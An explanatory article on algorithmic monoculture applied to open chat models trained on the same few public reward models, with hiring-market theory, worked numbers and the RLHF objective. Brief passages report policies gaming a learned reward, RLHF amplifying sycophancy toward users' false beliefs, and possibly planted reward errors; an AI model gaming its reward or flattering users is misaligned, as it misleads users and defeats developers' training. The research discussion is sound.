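# Algorithmic monoculture, outcome homogenization and shared reward models in open chat models

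## Reward models, public checkpoints and the idea of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same components. The opposite, in which they use different algorithms, is called polyculture. Both words come from farming. In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed more than 15 percent of the United States corn crop. Seed companies sold many different hybrids, but a large share of them had the same component, the Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which was especially susceptible to a toxin produced by one race of the fungus. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan brought the idea into the formal study of algorithms with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which deals with employers and lenders who screen applicants. They describe the usual worry as a trade-off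 in which a more accurate shared algorithm improves decisions in normal conditions but makes them much worse after an unexpected shock.

Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same individuals or cases receive bad outcomes from all decision-makers. The term comes from *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a paper led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. Suppose ten employers each reject one applicant in ten. If they decide independently, almost no one is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same program, each still rejects one applicant in ten, but those applicants are rejected everywhere. Monoculture means that decision-makers use the same systems, which does not necessarily homogenize outcomes. Bommasani's component-sharing hypothesis is that systems that share data or models tend to produce more homogeneous outcomes.

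The same worry may apply to a newer kind of system, open chat models, whose weights anyone can download. Many separate organizations make these models, but some train them on scores from the same few public reward models. Here a "case" is a prompt, and the bad outcome is a poor answer from every model a person might try.

### What a reward model is

A reward model scores a response to a prompt with a number meant to predict human preference. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs the score. In the reward models of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, this layer computes the score from the language model's internal representation of the response's last token.

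The training material is preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. People supply some of the labels and other language models supply many of the rest. The standard training method, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out in full, rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that $y_1$ is the better one is

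$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over all the labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon turned a public base model into a chat model, provides some realistic numbers. The team ran a public reward model over the HelpSteer3 dataset and got an average score of 9.60 for the chosen responses and 2.95 for the rejected ones. For a single pair with those scores, the gap is 6.65, so the formula gives the chosen response a 99.87 percent chance of being better, and the loss is about 0.001. If the label were reversed, the loss would be about 6.65, and training would push the two scores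 toward each other.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, the same reward model gave average scores of −4.23 for chosen responses and −8.41 for rejected ones, and a pair with those scores still gives the chosen response a 98.5 percent probability of being preferred. The zero point is meaningless, and units can't be compared between reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured the average distance between the scores of male and female versions of a sentence and found 0.002 on one reward model and 26.975 on another. They warn against reading that as a difference in bias, because each model has its own scale.

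Developers use these scores at three points in making a chat model. The best known is reinforcement learning, in which the chat model (called the policy during training) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Chang and colleagues did this with 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. They did not use the dataset's human labels in this training, so every reward came from the reward model.

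Best-of-n needs no training at all: the developer draws n responses from the chat model and keeps the one with the highest score.

A reward model can also label preference pairs. The developer collects several responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, records a higher-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and trains the chat model on these pairs. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) took five responses to each of 3,854 prompts and treated the score ranking as ground truth. For 444 of the prompts, about 12 percent, at least two responses had the same score, partly because the reward model ran in low-precision arithmetic.

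The same checkpoint can both label training data and grade the resulting models. In *AERO* (2026), a study of how to save on preference labels, one public reward model supplies the labels and is also the main evaluator, so an error in its scores could look like an improvement in the trained models. *AERO* also reports results from two outside judges. AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares the answers, agreed with the reward model in direction in all nine comparisons, though each covered only four training methods. Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, did not clearly separate the new method from the policy before training.

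### Why developers download a public one

The reward model in that study, like those used at Amazon and for the five-way rankings, belongs to Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward family. Its history shows what a developer saves by downloading a checkpoint, which is a saved and distributed set of a model's weights.

The first generation of Skywork-Reward models, from 2024, was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs selected from public data. For the second, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators checked part of the data under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine when a label depended on facts and to have code executed when it depended on whether a program worked. Language models then extended the labelling to similar pairs over eight rounds, and an automatic stage covered most of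 the data. The eight resulting reward models are free and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run beside the chat model during training.

Skywork's reward models also score well. One with 8 billion parameters comes first in the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, with 84.1 points, while random choice would score about 25 on most of the test. Skywork models fill 7 of the 21 places. Chang and colleagues used a public reward model partly because it kept their recipe reproducible and spared them new human labelling.

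Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work much worse when the reward model and the policy are built on different base models, and they advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model. That advice could lead developers to use a wider range of reward models. They could still rely on the same supplier, though, because the second generation of Skywork reward models includes versions built on Llama and others built on Qwen, two of the most common families of open language models. Not everyone follows the advice. The Amazon team used a Qwen-based Skywork checkpoint to train a GLM model, which belongs to a third family.

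### Three layers of sharing

Two developers can share a reward model in a strong sense or in weaker ones, and how they share it affects which failures they should expect to have in common.

Two teams that use the same reward model checkpoint in the same way will give the same response the same score, so they will overrate the same responses. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report of an open chat model from Switzerland, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

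The Amazon team used the Qwen version of the same size. Its weights and therefore its scores are different, but it was trained on the same **preference data**. Other developers have used this data too. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger reward model, was trained on a dataset derived from Skywork's 80,000 pairs, with an added grade for how much better the chosen response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained baseline reward models on both the Skywork and the INF-ORM data. Skywork's own second generation of reward models started from the 80,000 pairs and drew on more than 40 public sources. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) lists UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Magpie as commonly used datasets. Developers who share data can also share its flaws. Skywork's model card reports that the company removed 4,957 pairs from the first release of its data because they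 overlapped with questions in RewardBench, the main test for reward models. Anyone who had built on that release would still have those pairs.

The last layer is the **base model**, the language model from which the reward model was built. Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model and INF-ORM were both built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues counted the two weaker layers together and found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

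Direct evidence on how much reward models contribute to shared errors is thin and mixed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model scored the male version higher in about 73 percent of pairs. INF-ORM, whose data descend from Skywork's, showed no statistically significant preference, and two other models favoured the female version. They conclude that this bias depends largely on the individual training run. The models were more consistent in a second test, which paired a stereotypical sentence with one that reverses the stereotype: 12 of 16 significantly favoured the gender stereotype and none significantly favoured the reverse. For race and religion, the family of the base model predicted a reward model's behaviour better than its rank on RewardBench did. Models with common ancestry therefore share some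 errors but not others, and a list of their shared components is not enough to tell which.

### How concentrated the use is

Most open reward models are hosted on Hugging Face, the main platform for distributing open models. On 27 July 2026, Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded the platform's 30-day download counts for the five reward models they studied most closely.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench score | Downloads in 30 days |
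|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 92.8 | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 8 billion | 90.5 | 42,101 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 87.6 | 634 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 7 billion | 83.2 | 437 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 95.0 | 84 |

Two models account for 99 percent of these downloads. The highest-scoring model has the fewest, probably because of its size. These figures are not market shares, because the researchers chose the five models partly for their popularity, and their wider pool of 27 contains none of the second Skywork generation. The pool also lacks *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, which would come second in the table. LxzGordon's page for that model showed 62,006 downloads in a month at about the same time. The most popular models also change over time. Early in 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) picked out the most-downloaded reward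 models trained on two safety datasets, one from OpenAssistant and one from NCSOFT.

A download is also weak evidence of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) warn that old automated software keeps downloading models that nobody seriously uses. They corrected for this as far as they could in a history of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads, and the hundred largest developers for more than 90 percent. Concentration was highest in those years, as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which ranges from near 0 for many small suppliers to 1 for a monopoly. Since then, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 has risen from about 20 percent to more than half. Among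 models created in the year to August 2025, the largest developer account had 16.4 percent of downloads and the most popular model only 2.8 percent.

Open models as a whole have thus become less concentrated, but the headline figures do not separate out reward models, a small category that could easily have become more concentrated. Studies of model ancestry also miss reward models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models from the links that uploaders record when they fine-tune, compress, adapt or merge an existing model. A reward model leaves no such link, because its weights never enter the chat model it scores. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) followed fine-tuning links through 109,211 models and found even ordinary dependencies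 on models and datasets hard to establish, since the evidence is mostly whatever the uploader chose to write. No published census appears to link reward models to the chat models trained on their scores. The only evidence is a set of technical reports that name their reward model, and nobody knows how typical those reports are.

### One signal among several

Those reports also show that a reward model is now often a small part of training. Many developers get much of their training signal from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Others use a general language model to grade responses against written criteria. Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight stages and used the Skywork reward model only in the last, because a learned reward is easier to game than a test and using it late keeps the exposure short.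 They also found that the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complicated instructions. During that final stage, their model's win rate in creative writing rose from 38.6 to 53.0 percent, while scores on the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. If that pattern is general, a shared reward model would mainly affect open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

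The Swiss project has gone further. The first *Apertus* models combined Skywork scores with a language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, which rated answers on controversial subjects against a written charter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a successor trained first by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and then on preference labels from two newer Qwen models. Its developers kept the prompts from a public preference dataset but discarded the responses and labels. This replaces one shared evaluator with another, since the Qwen judges are also public checkpoints that any other developer can download.

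## Why developers converge on one evaluator, and when that lowers overall quality

Downloading the best public reward model is usually sensible for any one developer, but developers and users as a whole may be worse off when many do it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove the best-known theoretical result on this problem, that firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and collectively make worse decisions as a result. This can happen while the algorithm works as intended, without a shock like the one that destroyed the corn crop.

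### The hiring model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Candidate $i$ is worth $x_i$ to either firm, with $x_1 > x_2 > \dots > x_n$. The firms cannot see these values, so they rely on rankings that contain random errors. Each firm can produce its own ranking or use one from an outside vendor. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate and have independent errors. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they share the same errors.

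Two firms each hire one person, in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the top remaining candidate on the ranking it uses. Total quality is the sum of the two hires' values.

A parameter $\theta$ measures how accurate a ranking is. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the probability of each ranking changes smoothly with $\theta$, and that the true order becomes certain as $\theta$ grows. They also assume that, on average, a higher $\theta$ improves the first choice from the full pool and doesn't worsen the first choice after some candidates have left.

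The theorem needs two further conditions. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the values of the candidates that $\pi$ puts first and second. The first condition, "preference for the first position", is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0.$$

The condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either one is still better, on average, than the second choice on the same ranking. A firm that hires second gets the runner-up if it uses the same ranking as its rival, but with its own ranking it gets its first choice whenever the two rankings disagree at the top. So under the condition, the second firm prefers an independent ranking of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee should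 meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh, rather than take the runner-up from the first ranking.

The second condition, "preference for weaker competition", is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave the best candidate behind.

Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some higher accuracy for the shared ranking at which each firm does better using it, whatever its rival does, even though total quality would be higher if both firms used their own.

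The proof is short. Write $A$ for the shared ranking and $H$ for a firm's own. Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be what a firm can expect when it hires first with each, and let $U_{AH}$ be what it can expect when it hires second with its own ranking after a rival has used the shared one. The other combinations follow the same pattern. Suppose the rival uses the shared ranking. If that ranking were only as accurate as the firm's own, the firm would prefer its own, by the first condition. If it were almost perfect, the firm would prefer to share it. Somewhere in between, the firm is indifferent:

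$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH}.$$

The left side is total quality when both firms use the shared ranking, and the right side is total quality when neither does, which is higher because of the second condition. Making the shared ranking slightly more accurate gives each firm a strict incentive to adopt it, but most of the loss remains. If the rival uses its own ranking, the firm's errors are independent of the rival's whichever ranking the firm chooses, so the more accurate one is better. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

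### A worked case

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. The Mallows model is a convenient description of the errors: each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking $\phi$ times less likely, so a higher $\phi$ means greater accuracy. With three candidates, the probability that candidate $i$ comes first is

$$\Pr[\text{first} = i] = \frac{\phi^{-(i-1)}}{1 + \phi^{-1} + \phi^{-2}}.$$

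Let $\phi$ be 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the shared one. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the shared ranking 60.2 percent. The average values of the people hired are as follows.

| | First to hire | Second to hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own rankings | 71.43 | 52.72 | 124.15 |
| Both firms use the shared ranking | 73.88 | 50.00 | 123.88 |

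When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires first gains 2.45 and the other loses 2.72. The second firm gets the runner-up, who with these values is worth 50 on average however accurate the ranking is, so a better ranking does not help it. If it used its own ranking, it might hire the best candidate after its rival had missed them.

Each firm still adopts the shared ranking. Since either firm is equally likely to hire first, each can expect the following average:

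| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.07 | 61.35 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 64.08 | 61.94 |

The second row is better in both columns, so both firms adopt and get 61.94 each, though each would have got 62.07 if neither had adopted. Part of the harm from adopting falls on the rival, whose average drops from 62.07 to 61.35 when only one firm adopts.

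The paradox occurs only in a narrow range here. If the shared ranking has a $\phi$ between 2 and about 2.14, a firm whose rival has adopted it does better not to adopt it. Between about 2.14 and 2.22, both firms adopt it and total quality falls. Above about 2.22, both adopt it and total quality rises, so a shared evaluator that is much better than the alternatives does no harm of this kind.

### How general the result is, and how large the loss

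The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Another way to model errors is to add random noise to each candidate's value and rank the results. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that Gaussian noise and Laplacian noise, which has heavier tails, meet the conditions when there are three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplacian noise, they found a case in which the first condition fails and a firm does better by copying its rival.

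In the Plackett–Luce model, which draws the candidates one at a time with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta x_i}$, sharing an evaluator makes no difference. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models is the two-candidate case of this model. Shared reward models may still be harmful, because the formula describes how human preferences vary from one comparison to the next, and a trained reward model's mistakes need not follow the same pattern.

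The losses in the published examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates and Gaussian noise, total quality is about 4 percent lower when both firms share a ranking. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. The loss can be worse if some candidates cost more than they produce. In some of these cases, the best achievable total is positive but the total under sharing is negative.

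Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalized the model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that self-interested firms reach at least half of the best achievable total. No stronger guarantee holds in every case. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the loss can be much smaller outside pathological cases. Raghavan co-wrote the original theorem, and he and Brian Hedden, a philosopher, now argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

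### What carries over to reward models

Malik and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 350,000 preference pairs. It scored 72.8 on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, about 11 points below Skywork's free model of the same size. To test whether such differences matter in use, they had a chat model write 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected answers, so a developer who uses best-of-n has good reason to use the top-ranked checkpoint.

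Developers should have an even stronger incentive than hiring firms to converge on one evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the shared ranking has some reason to keep its own, because the rival may have overlooked someone good. In the worked case, this keeps the firm from adopting the shared ranking until its $\phi$ reaches about 2.14. A developer has no such reason, because selecting a response doesn't remove it from anyone else's pool. Only accuracy and cost matter, so any $\phi$ above 2 would be enough, and the public checkpoint is free.

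For the same reason, the theorem about total quality does not carry over directly. Suppose two developers use best-of-n to answer the same prompt, and each chooses among three responses worth 100, 50 and 0. Each developer's answer is worth 71.43 on average with its own reward model, if that model is as accurate as the firms' own rankings, and 73.88 with the more accurate shared one. Sharing improves both developers' average answers because neither has to choose second.

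Sharing a reward model is worse for a user who tries more than one chat model. With separate reward models whose errors are independent, each developer selects the worthless response with probability 1/7, or 14.3 percent, and both select it only 2.0 percent of the time. With the shared reward model, each developer selects it less often, 12.4 percent of the time, but whenever one does, so does the other, and a user who switches models after a worthless answer gets the same answer again.

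In this example, a user who asks both models and can recognize the better answer gets an average of 89.80 when the developers use separate reward models and 73.88 when they share one. Sharing lowers the average over all users if more than about 13 percent of them compare answers this way.

These numbers follow from the hiring model's assumptions, not from measurements of reward models, and they exaggerate the contrast between sharing an evaluator and using separate ones. Different chat models write different responses, so two developers sharing a reward model would not always choose the same response. Separately trained reward models often share preference data, so their errors would not be fully independent.

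### A reason not to take the top checkpoint

Reinforcement learning gives developers a different incentive from best-of-n. Malik and colleagues base their warning about mismatched base models on an experiment with 17 of their own reward models. They used each one to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Three of the reward models were deliberately poor, and training with one of them lowered the average to 38.0. The other 14 performed as follows.

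| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (9 models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2 models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

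Of the 14 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1 points. In best-of-n sampling, the higher-scoring model gave the best result of the 14 and the other gave the worst.

The reward model has to match the policy closely. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference removed most of the benefit. The training prompts also matter, since reward models that started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork's data did worse than those whose training included the kind of prompts used in PPO.

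This works against convergence on one checkpoint, but the evidence comes from only one policy and one algorithm. All 17 reward models also tokenized text the same way as the policy, so the experiment did not test more distant pairings. The Amazon team's success with a Qwen-based reward model and a GLM policy suggests that such pairings can work.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a top one, which would give them different weights but perhaps the same preference data. In the experiment, the nine well-matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark but produced policies of nearly equal quality. If that holds more widely, developers who use PPO could choose different reward models with little loss in quality.

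Convergence may also make it harder to find out which evaluator is best. Hedden and Raghavan study people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may abandon it and never discover their mistake. Suppose this happens with probability $p$ when everyone sees the same record. If $k$ separate groups each keep their own record, the probability that they all make the mistake is only $p^k$. Over a long enough period, the separate groups together are more likely to identify the better option.

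This result assumes that one person's choice does not limit anyone else's. Choosing a reward model fits that assumption better than hiring does. If developers all download the top reward model from one leaderboard, a better kind of reward model with poor early results may never be tried again. Hedden and Raghavan add that a little experimentation or variety in people's preferences can be enough to prevent this. A developer that trains its own matched reward model would supply some of that variety.

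### The exclusion objection

Many critics of monoculture care less about average quality than about who gets rejected. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision usually becomes a moral problem only when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because one arbitrary judgment can then shut a person out in many places at once. Bommasani and colleagues have the same worry about outcome homogenization.

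In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) describe a shared algorithm as a bottleneck. The bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities, and when it more strictly excludes those who fail. They argue that people need several routes to an opportunity and several ways of being assessed, so that the flaws of one test do not decide every outcome.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not leave more people without a job when the number of jobs is fixed. The first firm can hire only one person, so its runner-up may get the next job even if every firm uses the same ranking.

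In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. If every ranking is equally likely, C has a one in three chance of getting no job, whether the firms share a ranking or have separate ones. With a shared ranking, C misses out in the two of six possible orders that put C last. With separate rankings, C misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs: six where Firm 1 ranks A first and Firm 2 prefers B to C, and six where Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C can then miss out despite coming second in both rankings, for example if Firm 1 ranks them A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A.

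The same reasoning applies to social groups. If nothing is known about the algorithms, any given group is as likely to be shut out entirely under a shared algorithm as under a mixture. Knowing more about the algorithms can favor either arrangement. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm would certainly exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm ranked a group that way, a shared algorithm would certainly not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could.

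For hiring, this is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture leaves more people out. It does not work for chat models, because one user getting a good answer does not prevent another from getting one. Hedden and Raghavan do consider firms that hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, and they accept that a candidate would then have a better chance under polyculture. They object that this scenario simply assumes more jobs. The equivalent assumption is realistic for chat models, since the number of good answers is not fixed.

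A small change to their example shows how much depends on this. Suppose each firm accepts everyone except the candidate it ranks last. With a shared ranking, both firms still reject C in two of the six possible orders. With separate rankings, both reject C only when both rank C last, which happens in 4 of the 36 pairs of orders. C's risk of being rejected by both firms is now three times as high under monoculture, at one in three compared with one in nine.

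Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize, because every film festival and academy can give its acting prize to the same person. They expect competition to soften this effect, since audiences would lose interest in ceremonies that repeated an earlier result. They see a similar pressure on people who use generative AI to make content and need to stand out. Developers of chat models also want to stand out, but this may have little influence on their choice of reward model, because users cannot easily tell that two models fail for the same reason.

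Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared hiring algorithm would reject the same people year after year, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. This part of the reply is also weaker for chat models, because a published reward model checkpoint does not change. Its errors last for as long as developers keep using it, although a user may be able to avoid some of them by rewording a prompt.

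*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) gives the strongest result in favor of polyculture in hiring. In its model, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it, many firms compete for candidates, and each firm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus random noise. If the firms' errors are independent, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. A shared algorithm makes the same mistakes however many firms use it. However, it benefits the candidates who are hired, because every firm wants them and they can all work at their first-choice firm.

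Polyculture works well in this model because a candidate needs a high score from only one firm. Similarly, someone who tries several chat models needs only one good answer, provided they can recognize it. But if very large errors are common enough, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects luck, and a market with many separate algorithms chooses almost at random. Hedden and Raghavan consider the assumption of independent errors implausible, because algorithms often learn from overlapping data. This applies to reward models built from the same public preference data, so using several of them would probably help users less than these theoretical models predict. Hedden and Raghavan also note that one algorithm combining many separate assessments could match or beat polyculture.

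## How one reward model's errors enter several chat models

Developers usually stop using a reward model once the chat model is in service, unless they run best-of-n on live prompts. Its errors therefore reach most users only through the policies that developers train on it, and the same error can affect those policies quite differently.

### From a wrong score to a changed policy

In reinforcement learning, developers want high scores, but they usually also want the policy to stay close to the reference policy, which is the chat model as it was before this stage. A reward model that predicts preferences well on the responses in its training data may predict badly on the different responses that a trained policy writes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. For a prompt $x$, the usual aim is to maximize

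$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference policy.

The ideal policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

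where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line: the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change the first part, and the second part reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to explain why trained models become more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, though their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.

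For a bad response $b$ and a good response $g$, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi^*(g \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,b) - r(x,g)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward model overrates $b$ relative to $g$ by $\delta$. This error multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The factor does not depend on the policy, so it is the same for every developer who uses the reward model with the same $\beta$, whether the error is accidental or planted.

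If $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and a policy has only these two responses to choose from, the error multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that would have given the bad response 2 percent of the time with correct scores now gives it 13 percent of the time. For a policy that would have given it 20 percent of the time, the same error raises the rate to 65 percent.

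Shapira and colleagues show that the change in probability scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the bad response before the push, so a policy that almost always gives the right answer changes little. In the example, a policy that would have failed 0.1 percent of the time now fails 0.7 percent of the time.

A developer can miss an error of this kind when training still improves the model. Suppose the reference policy gave the bad response 30 percent of the time, and training with correct scores would have reduced that to 2 percent. With the error, training reduces it to 13 percent. The developer sees failures fall by more than half and has no reason to suspect that they should have fallen much further.

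The shared push also makes the policies fail on the same prompts more often. Suppose the reward model makes this error on one prompt in ten, and two policies would otherwise each fail 2 percent of the time on every prompt. With the error, each fails 3.1 percent of the time overall. Both fail together 0.21 percent of the time, compared with 0.10 percent if their failures were unrelated, because their extra failures occur on the same tenth of the prompts. If the developers used separate reward models, each wrong on its own random tenth, the rate of joint failure would return to 0.10 percent.

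Real policies have many possible responses to a prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the reference policy's own responses, it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$. Under a heavy penalty, the trait becomes more common if responses with it have a higher average score than responses without it. Under a light penalty, a few responses with extremely high scores can determine whether it becomes more common. The same reward model could therefore make one policy wordier and another terser, if long responses were among the first policy's highest-scoring responses and the second policy's lowest-scoring ones.

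### Best-of-n passes on the order of the scores

Best-of-n works differently, because only the ranking of the responses counts. If the reward model always scores the bad response above the good one, the developer ends up with the bad response unless all n draws are good. The probability of getting it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 16 draws, a policy that writes the bad response in 2 percent of draws delivers it 28 percent of the time, and one that writes it in 20 percent of draws delivers it 97 percent of the time.

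In best-of-n, a bad response that wins by 0.01 points does as much damage as one that wins by 10. An error that only narrows the good response's lead does no harm there, though it would still shift a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

A developer who runs best-of-n on live prompts can remove the error by replacing the reward model. Replacing it is not enough if the developer has trained the chat model on the selected responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such training can make the selected behavior persist in the chat model's weights.

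### How biased labels become a scoring error

Some scoring errors begin with the people who label the preference data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who label data under sustained stress, for example because many prompts concern self-harm or abuse, may come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They describe how this bias could pass from the labels to the policy.

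In one of their illustrations, 20 percent of the labels come from people in such a state, and the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. Over the whole dataset, that response gains 3 points. If the two responses were evenly matched before, it now wins 53 percent of comparisons. A reward model that fits this rate exactly under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the validating response a lead of

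$$\log \frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12.$$

Training then multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 1.27, which would raise the response's probability from 2 to 2.5 percent in one policy and from 20 to 24 percent in another. The one-point error in the earlier example is much larger. An evenly matched pair would produce it only if the bad response were labeled better 73 percent of the time.

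Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random mistakes, but it does not remove a consistent bias of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider raters who work for the same contractor under the same conditions and make similar judgments. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry about as much independent information as labels from 48 unrelated people. The average bias is still 3 points, but it is harder to estimate.

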